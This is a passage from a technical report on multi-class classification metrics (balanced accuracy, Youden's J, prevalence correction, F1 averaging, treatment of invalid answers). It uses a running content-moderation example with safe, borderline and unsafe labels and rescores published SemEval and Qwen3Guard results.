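|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 0.950 | 0.350 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.650 |
| Borderline | 0.500 | 0.053 | 0.447 | 0.169 | 0.331 |
| Unsafe | 0.500 | 0.026 | 0.474 | 0.056 | 0.444 |
| Mean | 0.650 | | 0.507 | | 0.475 |

With equal class sizes, the formula gives 2/3 × 0.475 + 1/3 = 0.650, which is the correct balanced accuracy. At the original class mix it gives 0.671, although balanced accuracy is still 0.650. Macro J changes because one-versus-rest false-positive rates, like specificity, depend on the mix of classes within the "rest".

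The exact condition follows from writing out the false-positive rate. As before, $c_{ki}$ is the share of class $k$'s items that get label $i$. The one-versus-rest false-positive rate for class $i$ is

$$f_i = \sum_{k\neq i}\frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_i}\,c_{ki}$$

Putting $J_i = R_i - f_i$ into the formula and simplifying shows that it holds exactly when

$$\sum_i f_i = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_i (1-R_i)$$

Every mistake on an item of class $k$ gives it some other label, so $1 - R_k$ is the sum of $c_{ki}$ over the labels $i \neq k$. The condition then becomes

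$$\sum_i\sum_{k\neq i}\left(\frac{\pi_k}{1-\pi_i}-\frac{1}{m-1}\right)c_{ki}=0$$

With two classes, the bracket is always zero. With three or more, all the brackets are zero, and the formula holds for every labeller, only if the classes are equally common. The formula can still hold for a particular labeller on an unequal set, for instance if, for each label, items from all the wrong classes get that label at the same rate. It does not hold for A at the original mix, where the false-positive rates add up to 0.429 instead of the required 0.525.

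Foulle avoids the problem by defining the multi-class J from balanced accuracy, as $(m \times \text{balanced accuracy} - 1)/(m-1)$. This gives 0.475 for A and 0.658 for B regardless of the class mix. Foulle also shows that changing the class mix can change the sign of a one-versus-rest J, which cannot happen with two classes. In one three-class example with five items per class, one class has a recall of 0.40 and a false-positive rate of 0.30, so its J is 0.10. Tripling the number of items in another class raises the first class's false-positive rate to 0.45 and lowers its J to −0.05, so the same classifier goes from better than chance to worse than chance on the first class.

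With three classes, balanced accuracy still does not depend on the class mix. But the slope argument for it no longer applies, because no single slope relates a class's true share to its reported share.

### Estimating class shares from an imperfect labeller

With three classes, the predicted share of each label depends on the prevalence of all three. For A's "unsafe" label,

$$q_{\text{unsafe}} = 0.0125\,\pi_{\text{safe}} + 0.10\,\pi_{\text{borderline}} + 0.50\,\pi_{\text{unsafe}}$$

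On the original 1,000 messages, this is 1.0% + 1.5% + 2.5% = 5%. That matches the true share only because the number of false alarms A raises happens to equal the number of unsafe messages it misses, 25 in each case.

A's match depends on the class mix. Suppose the messages are replies from one chatbot, and a second chatbot's replies are 91% safe, 3% borderline and 6% unsafe. The second chatbot gives more unsafe replies than the first, but A labels only 4.4% of its replies unsafe, compared with 5.0% of the first chatbot's. B makes the same error despite its higher macro recall, labeling 9.85% of the second chatbot's replies unsafe and 10.5% of the first's. In both cases, the drop in false alarms from having fewer borderline replies is larger than the rise in correct detections from having more unsafe ones.

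Real labellers also have lopsided confusion matrices. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) had language models label 20,000 pairs as "yes", "no" or "not applicable" in a test of compliance with international accounting standards. GPT-4.1 labelled 47% of the "not applicable" items "no", but only 15% of the "yes" items. These rates are measured against a majority vote of the models, not human labels, so they may understate errors that the models share. If the rates are accurate, they would distort comparisons between companies. For example, if two companies each fail 10% of the requirements, but 10% of the requirements do not apply to one company and 50% do not apply to the other, GPT-4.1's labels would give failure rates of about 26% and 39%.

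An evaluator who knows the error rates can undo the distortion. Writing $C$ for the matrix of the shares $c_{ij}$, with gold labels in the rows, and treating the shares as column vectors, the relation and its solution are

$$q = C^{\top}\pi, \qquad \hat\pi = (C^{\top})^{-1}q$$

This is the three-class counterpart of the Rogan–Gladen correction. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the method "adjusted count" and traces its two-class version back to at least 1966. The two-class version is in current use: *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian leanings in language models, applies it to its judge's verdicts on open-ended responses. For labeller A, the three-class solution for the unsafe share is

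$$\hat\pi_{\text{unsafe}} = 2.27\,q_{\text{unsafe}} - 0.44\,q_{\text{borderline}} - 0.01\,q_{\text{safe}}$$

For the second chatbot, A's predicted shares are 88.85% safe, 6.71% borderline and 4.44% unsafe, and the formula recovers the true 6%. Because the formula multiplies the reported unsafe share by 2.27, an error of one percentage point in that share becomes an error of more than two points in the estimate.

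Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, tested the multi-class correction on simulated data. They generated 1,000 items in six categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and simulated a judge that overused the middle ones. They estimated the judge's error rates from 200 further items with known categories.

| Category | True count | Judge's count | Corrected count |
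|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Strong reject | 50 | 39.8 | 53.7 |
| Weak reject | 300 | 321.6 | 279.9 |
| Weak accept | 250 | 311.7 | 264.5 |

The correction removed most of the error for "strong reject" and "weak accept". For "weak reject", it turned an overcount of about 22 into an undercount of about 20, and the standard error over ten repetitions grew from 3.4 to 11.8. Lee and colleagues warn that the number of error rates to estimate grows with the number of categories, and that each category needs enough gold-labelled examples. For rare categories, they suggest merging classes or assuming that the judge confuses only neighbouring grades.

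Like the two-class correction, this one needs stable error rates. Lee and colleagues show that if the error rates are stable and either known or well estimated, a difference in class mix between the gold-labelled set and the new set does not bias the two-class version. Some rival methods become biased because they take the probability of each class given the label from the gold-labelled set and apply it to the new set, although that probability depends on prevalence.

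### Rare classes with doubtful gold labels

The main objection to macro recall is that a small class can dominate it. In the running example, classifying one more unsafe message correctly raises macro recall by 1/(3 × 50), or 0.67 percentage points, while one more safe message raises it by 0.04 points, a sixteenth as much. Macro recall is meant to give examples from small classes more weight, but mistakes in their gold labels get the same extra weight.

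Suppose a review finds that five messages marked unsafe were really borderline, and that A had labelled all five borderline. A's recall becomes 25/45 for the unsafe class and 80/155 for the borderline class. Correcting these five labels, one in every 200 messages, raises macro recall from 0.650 to 0.674 but accuracy only from 0.860 to 0.865.

The SemEval task on politicians' answers has the same weakness. Its final evaluation set has only 35 clear non-replies, so misclassifying one lowers macro recall by almost one point, compared with 0.28 points for an ambivalent answer. Annotators also disagreed most about the boundary between these two classes, so some of the most heavily weighted items may have debatable labels.

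Collot and colleagues acknowledge that rare classes with sparse or noisy annotations can make balanced accuracy volatile, and that some users may prefer to reweight the classes. Weighting each recall by its class's prevalence gives accuracy again. Weights fixed in advance, for example by how serious each kind of miss would be, keep the score independent of the class mix and can still give less influence to a class with unreliable annotations.

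## F1 and its averages

Labeller A has the higher macro precision and labeller B the higher macro recall, so these two figures do not settle which is better. F1 combines precision and recall in one number. For a single class it is their harmonic mean:

$$F_i = \frac{2}{1/P_i + 1/R_i} = \frac{2P_iR_i}{P_i+R_i} = \frac{2\,n_{ii}}{g_i+h_i}$$

$g_i$ and $h_i$ are the row and column totals for class $i$, so $P_i = n_{ii}/h_i$ and $R_i = n_{ii}/g_i$. For A's unsafe class, F1 is 2 × 25/(50 + 50) = 0.50.

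| Class | F1, A | F1, B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | 0.933 | 0.902 |
| Borderline | 0.556 | 0.593 |
| Unsafe | 0.500 | 0.516 |

### What F1 ignores and what it punishes

The F1 formula does not include true negatives. If the moderation team added 10,000 safe messages and A labelled them all "safe", A's F1 for the unsafe class would stay at 0.50, while its one-versus-rest accuracy for that class would rise from 0.95 to 0.995. This is the main reason to prefer F1 to one-versus-rest accuracy for a rare class. The extra messages still count towards F1 for the safe class, where they are true positives. Grandini and colleagues point out that every cell of the confusion matrix affects the results once F1 is calculated for each class in turn.

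The harmonic mean penalizes a large difference between precision and recall. Grandini and colleagues compare a model with 0.80 for both to a model with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1. The ordinary average is 0.80 for both models, but F1 is 0.80 for the first and 0.75 for the second. F1 is always less than twice the smaller of precision and recall, so the penalty grows quickly as either approaches zero. A labeller with a precision of 0.05 for some class cannot get an F1 above 0.10 for that class, even if it finds every item in it.

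F1 is also lower when a labeller uses a label too often or too rarely. B labels 105 messages unsafe, although only 50 are. Even if those 105 included all 50 unsafe messages, B's F1 for the unsafe class would be only 100/155 = 0.645.

### Three ways to average

There are three common ways to turn the class figures into one score, and authors use the name "macro F1" for two of them.

| Average | A | B |
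|---|---:|---:|
| Mean of the class F1s | 0.663 | 0.670 |
| F1 of macro precision and macro recall | 0.665 | 0.691 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.854 | 0.836 |

B has a slightly higher mean class F1. It leads by 0.038 on borderline and 0.016 on unsafe but trails by 0.031 on safe, so the differences nearly cancel.

Weighted F1 averages the class F1 scores, weighting each by the class's prevalence. The safe class has a weight of 0.80, so A's lead there outweighs B's leads in the two smaller classes. The weighted F1 scores are close to the accuracies of 0.860 and 0.820.

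B has a clearer lead when F1 is calculated from macro precision and macro recall. B's precision is high for "safe" and low for "unsafe", and averaging over the classes before taking the harmonic mean reduces the effect of the low value. A's precision and recall are closer together within each class, so the change of formula barely raises its score.

### Macro F1 depends on the class mix

Macro F1 gives each class the same weight, which is why authors often choose it, but it still depends on the class mix because each class's F1 includes precision, which changes with the mix. When all three classes have 800 messages and A's error rates stay the same, A's F1 falls from 0.933 to 0.745 for safe, falls slightly to 0.544 for borderline and rises from 0.500 to 0.620 for unsafe. A's macro F1 falls from 0.663 to 0.636, while B's rises from 0.670 to 0.770.

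The ranking can also reverse. If 90% of messages were safe and borderline messages remained three times as common as unsafe ones, A would lead on macro F1 by 0.629 to 0.586. B leads on macro recall by the same margin in all three cases. Macro F1 therefore lacks prevalence invariance, one of Opitz's five properties.

Opitz also shows that, with three classes, a program that ignores the text can get a macro F1 of at most 1/3, and only if it uses each label as often as that class occurs. On the moderation team's messages, a guesser that matches the class mix (80% "safe", 15% "borderline" and 5% "unsafe") gets 0.333, and one that uses the three labels equally often gets 0.255. Macro recall is 1/3 for both. Opitz suggests that macro F1 may be popular because it rewards correctness in every class and also some fit to the data at hand. Rewarding that fit is a drawback if the labeller will later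 work on a different class mix.

### Two formulas called "macro F1"

Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, compare the mean of the class F1s with the F1 of macro precision and macro recall, which they call the "F1 of averages". They prove that the F1 of averages is never the lower of the two. With $m$ classes, the gap is

$$\Delta = \frac{2}{m\sum_i (P_i+R_i)}\;\sum_{i<j}\frac{(P_iR_j-P_jR_i)^2}{(P_i+R_i)(P_j+R_j)}$$

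The sum leaves out any class whose precision and recall are both zero. Each remaining term is a square divided by a positive number, so the gap cannot be negative. It is zero only if precision equals recall in every class. A pair of classes contributes most when one has high precision and low recall and the other has the reverse. B's gap is 0.021, and about 70% of it comes from the safe/unsafe pair.

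With $m$ classes, the largest possible gap approaches 0.5 when $m$ is even and $0.5 - 1/(2m^2)$ when $m$ is odd. For three classes, this limit is 0.444. The table below uses the pattern in Opitz and Burst's proof, and its gap is close to the limit.

| Gold label | Predicted safe | Predicted borderline | Predicted unsafe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe | 1 | 99 | 0 | 100 |
| Borderline | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
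| Unsafe | 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Total | 1 | 199 | 1 | 201 |

This labeller calls almost everything borderline and gets 3 of 201 messages right, an error rate of 98.5%. Its precision is 1 for safe and unsafe, because its single prediction of each is correct, and 0.005 for borderline. Its recall is 0.01 for safe and unsafe and 1 for borderline. Every class F1 is 0.02 or less, and their mean is 0.017. But macro precision is 0.668 and macro recall is 0.340, so the F1 of averages is 0.451, well above the 0.333 that any guesser gets on this formula.

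Gaps this large occur only with extreme error patterns. In Opitz and Burst's simulations with moderately uneven classes, the two formulas differed by up to about two percentage points, which is still enough to change a ranking. In one of their two-class examples, shifting a classifier's errors towards one label raises the F1 of averages from 0.50 to 0.55 but lowers the mean of the class F1s from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend the mean of the class F1s and ask authors at least to say which formula they used.

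Confusing the two has affected at least one competition entry. Fang, Fang and Nguyen entered a SemEval-2023 task on the human values behind arguments. According to Opitz, they reported that they did not know, while training and validating their system, that the organisers computed macro F1 from the averages of precision and recall. They had therefore been selecting models by a different score from the one used to rank their entry.

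A misprint adds to the confusion. Grandini and colleagues define macro F1 as the F1 of averages, but print it as

$$2\cdot\frac{\bar P\cdot\bar R}{\bar P^{-1}+\bar R^{-1}}$$

where $\bar P$ and $\bar R$ are macro precision and macro recall. This mixes the two correct forms of the harmonic mean: the numerator belongs with $\bar P+\bar R$, and the denominator belongs with a numerator of 1. The printed formula equals the correct value multiplied by $\bar P\bar R$, so it gives 0.294 for A instead of 0.665. Their formula for the F1 of a single class is right.

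Binkhonain and Zhao (2023), in *A Machine Learning Approach for Hierarchical Classification of Software Requirements*, print the same faulty formula in a passage that cites Grandini and colleagues. They probably did not compute their scores with it. They report a macro average of 0.51 for a system with an accuracy of 0.63. For the printed formula to give a macro F1 of 0.51, macro precision and macro recall would have to average at least 0.80, which is implausible at that accuracy.

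### When a mistake raises weighted F1

Weighted F1 can go up when the labeller makes another mistake. Suppose a set has 10 safe, 10 borderline and 10 unsafe messages. The labeller gets every safe message right, calls every borderline message unsafe and calls every unsafe message borderline. The class F1s are 1, 0 and 0, and weighted F1 is 0.333. Now add one more safe message, which the labeller wrongly calls borderline. The safe F1 falls to 20/21 = 0.952, but the safe class's weight rises from 10/30 to 11/31, so weighted F1 rises to 0.338. Accuracy falls from 0.333 to 0.323.

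The extra message slightly lowers the F1 of its own class and increases the weight of that class. If the class has a much higher F1 than the rest, the added weight can more than offset the drop, so weighted F1 rises. Opitz gives the derivative of weighted F1 with respect to each kind of mistake, and its only positive term cannot exceed 0.5. An added mistake can therefore raise the score only when weighted F1 is below about 0.5, which is not the case for A or B.

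Opitz finds no clear reason to prefer weighted F1 to accuracy, which has a simpler meaning and never rises when the classifier makes another mistake. Binkhonain and Zhao criticise the use of weighted F1 to evaluate NoRBERT, an earlier classifier of software requirements, because large classes dominate the score.

### A class that the labeller never predicts

If a labeller never uses a label, its precision for that class is 0/0. The count form of F1, $2n_{ii}/(g_i+h_i)$, is still defined and equals zero if the class has gold items. Opitz and Burst likewise set precision, recall and F1 to zero whenever a denominator is zero.

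The convention makes a large difference for the program that always answers "safe". Its F1 for safe is 0.889. Its macro F1 is 0.296 if the other two classes count as zero, and 0.889 if they are left out. The F1 of averages is also 0.296 if undefined precisions count as zero, and 0.471 if they are left out of the average. Zero is the sensible choice, since the program finds no borderline or unsafe messages.

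Syed and Pedersen report that a baseline that always answers "ambivalent" gets a macro F1 of 0.27 on the public test set of SemEval-2026 Task 6, the contest on politicians' answers. This score is consistent with counting F1 as zero for the two classes the baseline never predicts. Leaving those classes out of the average would give 0.80.

Setting F1 to zero is a worse choice when the class is also missing from the gold labels. This can happen when an evaluator splits a small test set by topic or language. If a subset has no unsafe messages and the labeller predicts none, F1 for that class is 0/0 under every formula. Setting it to zero would give a perfect labeller a macro F1 of 0.667. An evaluator can avoid this by averaging over only the classes present in the subset, but the result can't be compared with averages over all three classes.

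### The cut-off that maximises F1

When a labeller returns probabilities, the evaluator or developer can choose the minimum probability for giving a message a label. The cut-off that maximises F1 is usually not 0.5.

Take the unsafe class alone, and suppose that the probabilities are accurate, so that 30% of the messages with a probability of 0.30 really are unsafe. Labelling one more message unsafe, with probability $p$, adds $p$ to the expected number of correct predictions and 1 to the number of predictions. In the fraction $2n_{ii}/(g_i+h_i)$, the numerator grows by $2p$ and the denominator by 1. The fraction rises exactly when $2p$ is greater than its current value. It therefore pays to keep adding messages, from the most probable downwards, until

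$$p = \frac{F^*}{2}$$

where $F^*$ is the highest F1 that the labeller can reach. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy published this result in 2014. If the best possible F1 is 0.50, the cut-off is 0.25, and it can never be above 0.5.

Under this rule, a labeller that cannot distinguish between messages maximises F1 by flagging all of them, even if it gives each only a 5% chance of being unsafe. Calling every message unsafe gives an F1 of 0.095, so the cut-off is half of that, 0.048, which is below 0.05.

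With three classes, each message must get exactly one label, so the classes compete. If the totals are already large, giving a message the label $j$ changes that class's F1 by about

$$\frac{2p_j-F_j}{g_j+h_j}$$

and the label with the largest value does most for macro F1. Take a message with a 70% chance of being safe and a 30% chance of being unsafe, and use A's totals. The label "safe" adds (1.40 − 0.933)/1,630, or about 0.0003, to the safe F1. The label "unsafe" adds (0.60 − 0.50)/100, or 0.0010, to the unsafe F1. Macro F1 therefore favours "unsafe" for a message that is probably safe, and accuracy favours "safe". For messages that are either safe or unsafe, the switch comes at a probability of about 0.27. These cut-offs depend on the class sizes, so a cut-off tuned on one class mix may not suit another.

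A labeller that returns only hard labels has no cut-off to adjust, but developers can use the prompt to shift its labels in the same direction. Thomas and colleagues note that some teams in SemEval-2026 Task 6 included the class frequencies in their prompts. This helps macro F1 if the frequencies are right, but the class mix can change between sets, as it did in that contest.

### The 2017 tweet contest under other metrics

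Opitz's rescoring of the SemEval-2017 tweet contest also covers accuracy and the F1 averages. The table shows the joint winners, DataStories and BB_twtr, as well as LIA, which came third of 37, and NNEMBs, which came fifth.

| Team | Macro recall | Accuracy | Mean of class F1s | F1 of averages | Weighted F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DataStories | 0.681 | 0.651 | 0.654 | 0.668 | 0.645 |
| BB_twtr | 0.681 | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.678 | 0.651 |
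| LIA | 0.676 | 0.661 | 0.660 | 0.669 | 0.657 |
| NNEMBs | 0.669 | 0.664 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.664 |

NNEMBs had the highest accuracy, ahead of both joint winners, and the highest weighted F1. It also tied for first place on the mean of the class F1s. The order of NNEMBs and DataStories depends on which macro F1 formula is used. NNEMBs is ahead on the mean of the class F1s but behind on the F1 of averages.

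NNEMBs's recall varies much less across classes than either winner's, so its accuracy would depend less on the class mix. Opitz suggests that someone unsure of the future mix might prefer NNEMBs. But the class mix of the test set helped NNEMBs on macro F1. When Opitz rescaled the confusion matrices to equal class sizes, the mean of the class F1s was 0.677 for both winners, 0.675 for LIA and 0.673 for NNEMBs, which puts the systems in the same order as macro recall does.

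### Class-level results from SemEval-2026 Task 6

Thomas and colleagues print the formula for their official score, which is the mean of the class F1s. The winning system got 0.89, and the next two got 0.85. One of those two is the combination of Grok and Gemini by Tzouvaras and colleagues, with these results on the 237 answers of the final evaluation set:

| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
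| Clear reply | 0.842 | 0.812 | 0.826 |
| Ambivalent | 0.823 | 0.872 | 0.847 |
| Clear non-reply | 0.936 | 0.829 | 0.879 |

The mean of the class F1s is 0.851, and the F1 of the averaged precision and recall is 0.852. Precision and recall are close within each class, so the choice of formula hardly matters. Relabelling a single answer has a larger effect. Macro F1 would fall by 0.7 percentage points if one correctly labelled clear non-reply were relabelled as ambivalent, and by 0.3 points if one correctly labelled ambivalent answer were relabelled as a clear reply.

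On the public test set, the system's last step, which moves some votes to "ambivalent", raised accuracy from 0.805 to 0.828 and macro F1 from 0.794 to 0.810, but lowered macro recall from 0.856 to 0.824. The step lowered recall in the two smaller classes, but fewer ambivalent answers were mislabeled as one of those classes. Each such error has little effect on macro recall because it counts only as a miss in the larger ambivalent class, while in macro F1 it also reduces the precision of a smaller class.

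Several papers report per-class F1 scores on the public test set. *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* covers two ensembles, one of three prompted language models and one of eight encoders, which are smaller models trained on the labelled examples. Kawada (2026), in *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6*, prompts GLM-4.7 to label each answer and then check its lower-confidence labels. Sage and Greco train the encoder RoBERTa-large, and Syed and Pedersen train another encoder, DeBERTa-v3-base.

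| System | Clear reply | Ambivalent | Clear non-reply | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Three language models | 0.707 | 0.853 | 0.784 | 0.781 |
| GLM-4.7 with checks | 0.629 | 0.810 | 0.750 | 0.730 |
| Eight encoders | 0.610 | 0.824 | 0.681 | 0.705 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.577 | 0.798 | 0.608 | 0.661 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.558 | 0.733 | 0.618 | 0.636 |

All five systems do worst on clear replies, although clear non-replies are much rarer, so small class size is not the main difficulty. Most mistakes are confusions between clear and ambivalent replies, and these lower F1 more for clear replies because that class is the smaller of the two.

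As a baseline, the program that always answers "ambivalent" has an F1 of 0.80 for that class, which is higher than DeBERTa-v3-base's and about the same as RoBERTa-large's. A system can therefore get a high F1 for a common class without any skill, and it is the other two columns that distinguish these models from the program.

Published macro F1 values are worth checking against the confusion matrix. Syed and Pedersen's matrix gives a macro F1 of 0.636, the value in this report's table and in their text, but their results table lists 0.66. Calculating F1 from the averaged precision and recall gives 0.648, so that formula does not explain the difference.

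Kawada's baseline is more puzzling. Kawada reports that the checks raised GLM-4.7's macro F1 from 0.559 to 0.730, while accuracy fell from 0.776 to 0.753, or seven fewer correct answers. Macro F1 can rise while accuracy falls, but this rise looks too large. One of the two checks can only change "ambivalent" to "clear reply", and Kawada reports that this check alone raised macro F1 by 0.149 while the number of correct answers fell by 17. If both results start from the same first labels, no set of changes that fits those accuracies and the 102 checks made could raise macro F1 by more than about 0.08.

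The baseline may come from a separate run with different first labels. Or the average may have included a fourth, empty class, such as one for answers the program could not read. Three class F1s with a mean of 0.745 would then average 0.559 over four classes, and the checks would have lowered macro F1 slightly instead of raising it.

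## Merged classes and answers that carry no valid label

Many safety benchmarks have only two gold labels, safe and unsafe. To test a three-class labeller on them, an evaluator has to merge borderline with either safe or unsafe, and that choice can change which labeller scores higher. In the running example, labeller A has a slightly higher F1 than labeller B when borderline is merged with unsafe, but B has the higher F1 when it is merged with safe.

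| Borderline counts as | Labeller | True positives | False positives | False negatives | F1 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unsafe | A | 130 | 40 | 70 | 0.703 |
| Unsafe | B | 172 | 120 | 28 | 0.699 |
| Safe | A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0.500 |
| Safe | B | 40 | 65 | 10 | 0.516 |

When borderline counts as safe instead of unsafe, the positive class shrinks from 200 messages to 50, and a high F1 is harder to reach on a rarer class. For example, the F1 of a program that flags every message falls from 0.333 to 0.095. The drop from about 0.70 to 0.50 therefore does not show that either labeller got worse.

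Merging two classes never lowers accuracy, because mistaking one for the other now counts as correct. A's accuracy rises from 0.860 to 0.890 if borderline is merged with unsafe, and to 0.950 if it is merged with safe, but never flagging anything would do at least as well as that 0.950. Evaluators should therefore not compare two-class accuracy with three-class accuracy.

### Strict and loose scoring in Qwen3Guard

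Qwen3Guard labels text as safe, controversial or unsafe, but the public benchmarks that Qwen tested it on have two classes. Qwen scored each benchmark twice. Strict mode counts "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. These are the F1 scores of the largest version (8 billion parameters) on English prompts, next to those of PolyGuard-Qwen-7B, the strongest rival:

| Benchmark | Strict | Loose | PolyGuard |
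|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ToxicChat | 0.689 | 0.828 | 0.715 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.688 | 0.813 | 0.741 |
| Aegis | 0.914 | 0.760 | 0.903 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.861 | 0.825 | 0.863 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.995 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
| HarmBench | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| WildGuardTest | 0.889 | 0.856 | 0.881 |
| Average | 0.862 | 0.863 | 0.870 |

Qwen reports an average of 0.900 for this model, using the better mode on each benchmark, according to a note under the table. When the same mode is used on every benchmark, whichever it is, Qwen3Guard averages slightly below PolyGuard.

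An experiment with the 4-billion-parameter version supports the same conclusion. Without the controversial label, its average F1 on these benchmarks was 0.858. With the label, the average was 0.856 in strict mode, 0.851 in loose mode, and 0.894 when the better mode was chosen for each benchmark. The third label improved the average only by allowing that choice. On ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation and Aegis, the two-label model scored between the strict and loose results, as one would expect if it applied a single intermediate standard to doubtful prompts.

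Qwen defends choosing a mode for each benchmark on the grounds that the benchmarks follow different policies. Aegis is strict about doubtful prompts and OpenAI Moderation is permissive, so no single rule suits both. This is a fair argument for having the label, since a company that knows its own policy can set the mode in advance. It gives less support to the average of 0.900, because Qwen picked each mode by its score on the test labels. Picking the mode on a small separate sample would probably give nearly the same result, since the modes differ by 12 to 15 points on the three benchmarks that matter most. The comparison with PolyGuard would still be unfair unless PolyGuard's strictness could also be adjusted for each benchmark.

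The choice of mode matters much less when the model judges chatbot replies. On seven English reply benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter version averages 0.836 in strict mode, 0.824 in loose mode, and 0.839 when the better mode is used for each benchmark. The best rival averages 0.799, so Qwen3Guard leads in either mode. The choice matters a great deal on RTP-LX, a multilingual set of prompts, where strict mode gets 0.921 in English and loose mode gets 0.748. Across 30 less common languages, strict mode averages 0.839 and loose mode 0.439.

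None of these scores shows whether "controversial" is the right label for the items that get it. The benchmarks have only two gold labels, so they can't distinguish prompts that reasonable moderators disagree about from prompts that were merely hard for the model to classify.

Researchers face the same choice when they use a guard model to measure other models. *SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) tests Arabic language models with several guards, including Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 4. Llama Guard 4 labels replies only safe or unsafe, so comparing the two guards requires deciding whether Qwen3Guard's "controversial" counts as safe or unsafe. In the running example, A flags 5% or 17% of messages, depending on that decision.

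### F1 over two of the three classes

Some contests keep three classes but leave one out of the average. From 2013 to 2016, SemEval's organisers ranked systems in the tweet-sentiment contests by the mean F1 of the positive and negative classes, leaving out neutral. In the SemEval-2016 stance contest, the classes were "favour", "against" and "neither", and the organisers averaged F1 over only the first two. They regarded "neither" as a background class, like the irrelevant documents in a search task.

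Omitting a class differs from merging classes because confusing the two remaining classes still counts as a mistake. The omitted class also still affects the score. If neutral is omitted, labeling a neutral tweet positive is a false positive for the positive class, and labeling a positive tweet neutral is a false negative. Only correctly labeled neutral tweets have no effect.

If the moderation team leaves out the safe class, the mean F1 of the other two classes is 0.528 for A and 0.555 for B. B's lead grows from 0.007 over three classes to 0.027 because safe is the one class on which A is better.

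Pooling the counts of the borderline and unsafe classes, instead of averaging their F1s, shows how merging puts A ahead:

$$\text{pooled F1: } \frac{2\times 100}{370}=0.541 \text{ (A)}, \quad \frac{2\times 140}{492}=0.569 \text{ (B)}$$

$$\text{merged F1: } \frac{2\times 130}{370}=0.703 \text{ (A)}, \quad \frac{2\times 172}{492}=0.699 \text{ (B)}$$

Merging borderline and unsafe leaves each labeller's denominator unchanged but counts the messages it confused between the two as correct, 30 for A and 32 for B. These messages raise A's score more than B's because A uses the two labels less often, so its denominator is smaller.

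Authors may call an average over two classes "macro F1", but it is not comparable with an average over three. They should report the number of classes averaged next to the score.

### Answers with no valid label

Now suppose that A gives an invalid answer, such as a refusal, for 20 of the 50 unsafe messages and labels the other 30 in the same proportions as before. The unsafe row becomes 6 safe, 9 borderline and 15 unsafe, plus 20 invalid. The other rows stay the same. The evaluator has several ways to score this:

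| Treatment of the 20 invalid answers | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Drop the messages | 0.867 | 0.644 |
| Count them as misses | 0.850 | 0.612 |
| Add "invalid" as a fourth class | 0.850 | 0.459 |

A's accuracy was 0.860 before the refusals. Dropping the 20 refused messages raises it to 0.867, because A was right on only half of the unsafe messages and the test set now contains fewer of them. A therefore appears to improve by refusing to answer. Recall for the unsafe class stays at 0.50 if the refused messages are dropped, but A now finds only 15 of all 50 unsafe messages. That is a recall of 0.30, which is the relevant figure for a team that needs every message labelled.

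The macro F1 of 0.459 is an artefact of counting "invalid" as a fourth class. No message has the gold label "invalid", so F1 for that class is zero whatever A answers, and macro F1 becomes the sum of the other three F1s divided by four. Even one invalid answer in a million would cut macro F1 by a quarter in this way.

Invalid answers also break the identity between micro F1 and accuracy, because each one is a false negative for its gold class but a false positive for none of the three. If $T$ of $N$ answers are correct and $U$ are invalid, then

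$$\text{micro precision}=\frac{T}{N-U},\qquad \text{micro recall}=\frac{T}{N},\qquad \text{micro F1}=\frac{2T}{2N-U}$$

For A, micro precision is 850/980 = 0.867, micro recall is 850/1,000 = 0.850 and micro F1 is 1,700/1,980 = 0.859. Micro F1 lies between the accuracy that excludes invalid answers and the accuracy that counts them as wrong.

A developer can also give invalid answers a fallback label. If the team's program sends them to the human reviewer as "borderline", macro F1 is 0.599 and accuracy is 0.850. If it labels them "unsafe", macro F1 is 0.713 and accuracy is 0.870, both higher than before A began refusing. The second rule works well here only because all the refusals are on unsafe messages. Either rule is legitimate if the deployed system also follows it, because the rule is then part of the labeller. It is not legitimate to choose a rule after seeing which one scores best on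 the test set.

A catch-all class with its own meaning should not also serve as the fallback label for malformed replies. In *Ain't Nothing But a Survey?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2025) had language models sort Germans' reasons for taking part in a survey into 22 categories. "Other" was for meaningful reasons that fitted nowhere else, and "No reason" included answers such as "don't know". Both categories have gold items, so filing a model's malformed replies under "Other" would add false positives to a real category and hide the failures.

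### What scikit-learn does

The treatment of invalid answers often depends on software defaults. In scikit-learn, the Python library with the *confusion_matrix* function, different functions treat the same data differently. Suppose the program stores the 20 answers as the text "invalid":

| Calculation | Effect of the invalid answers | Result |
|---|---|---:|
| *f1_score*, macro, no list of classes | They form a fourth class | 0.459 |
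| *f1_score*, macro, with the three classes listed | They count as misses | 0.612 |
| Macro F1 from *confusion_matrix*, with the three classes listed | They disappear | 0.644 |
| *f1_score*, micro, with the three classes listed | They count as misses only | 0.859 |
| *recall_score*, macro, no list of classes | They form a class with a recall of zero | 0.438 |
| *balanced_accuracy_score* | They count as misses | 0.583 |

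Without a list of labels, *f1_score* averages over every label in the gold labels or the predictions. Given a list of the three real classes, it averages over only those classes but still counts invalid answers as false negatives. With the same list, *confusion_matrix* drops any item whose gold or predicted label is not on it, without warning, so the unsafe row adds up to 30 instead of 50.

The last two rows of the table both measure macro recall, but they handle classes with no gold items differently. *balanced_accuracy_score* ignores these classes and gives a warning, while *recall_score* by default counts their recall as zero.

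The library's *classification_report* function normally prints a line for accuracy. If the data contain a label that is not on the list, it prints a line called "micro avg" instead, which is a useful clue that such a label is present.

### How recent papers score invalid answers

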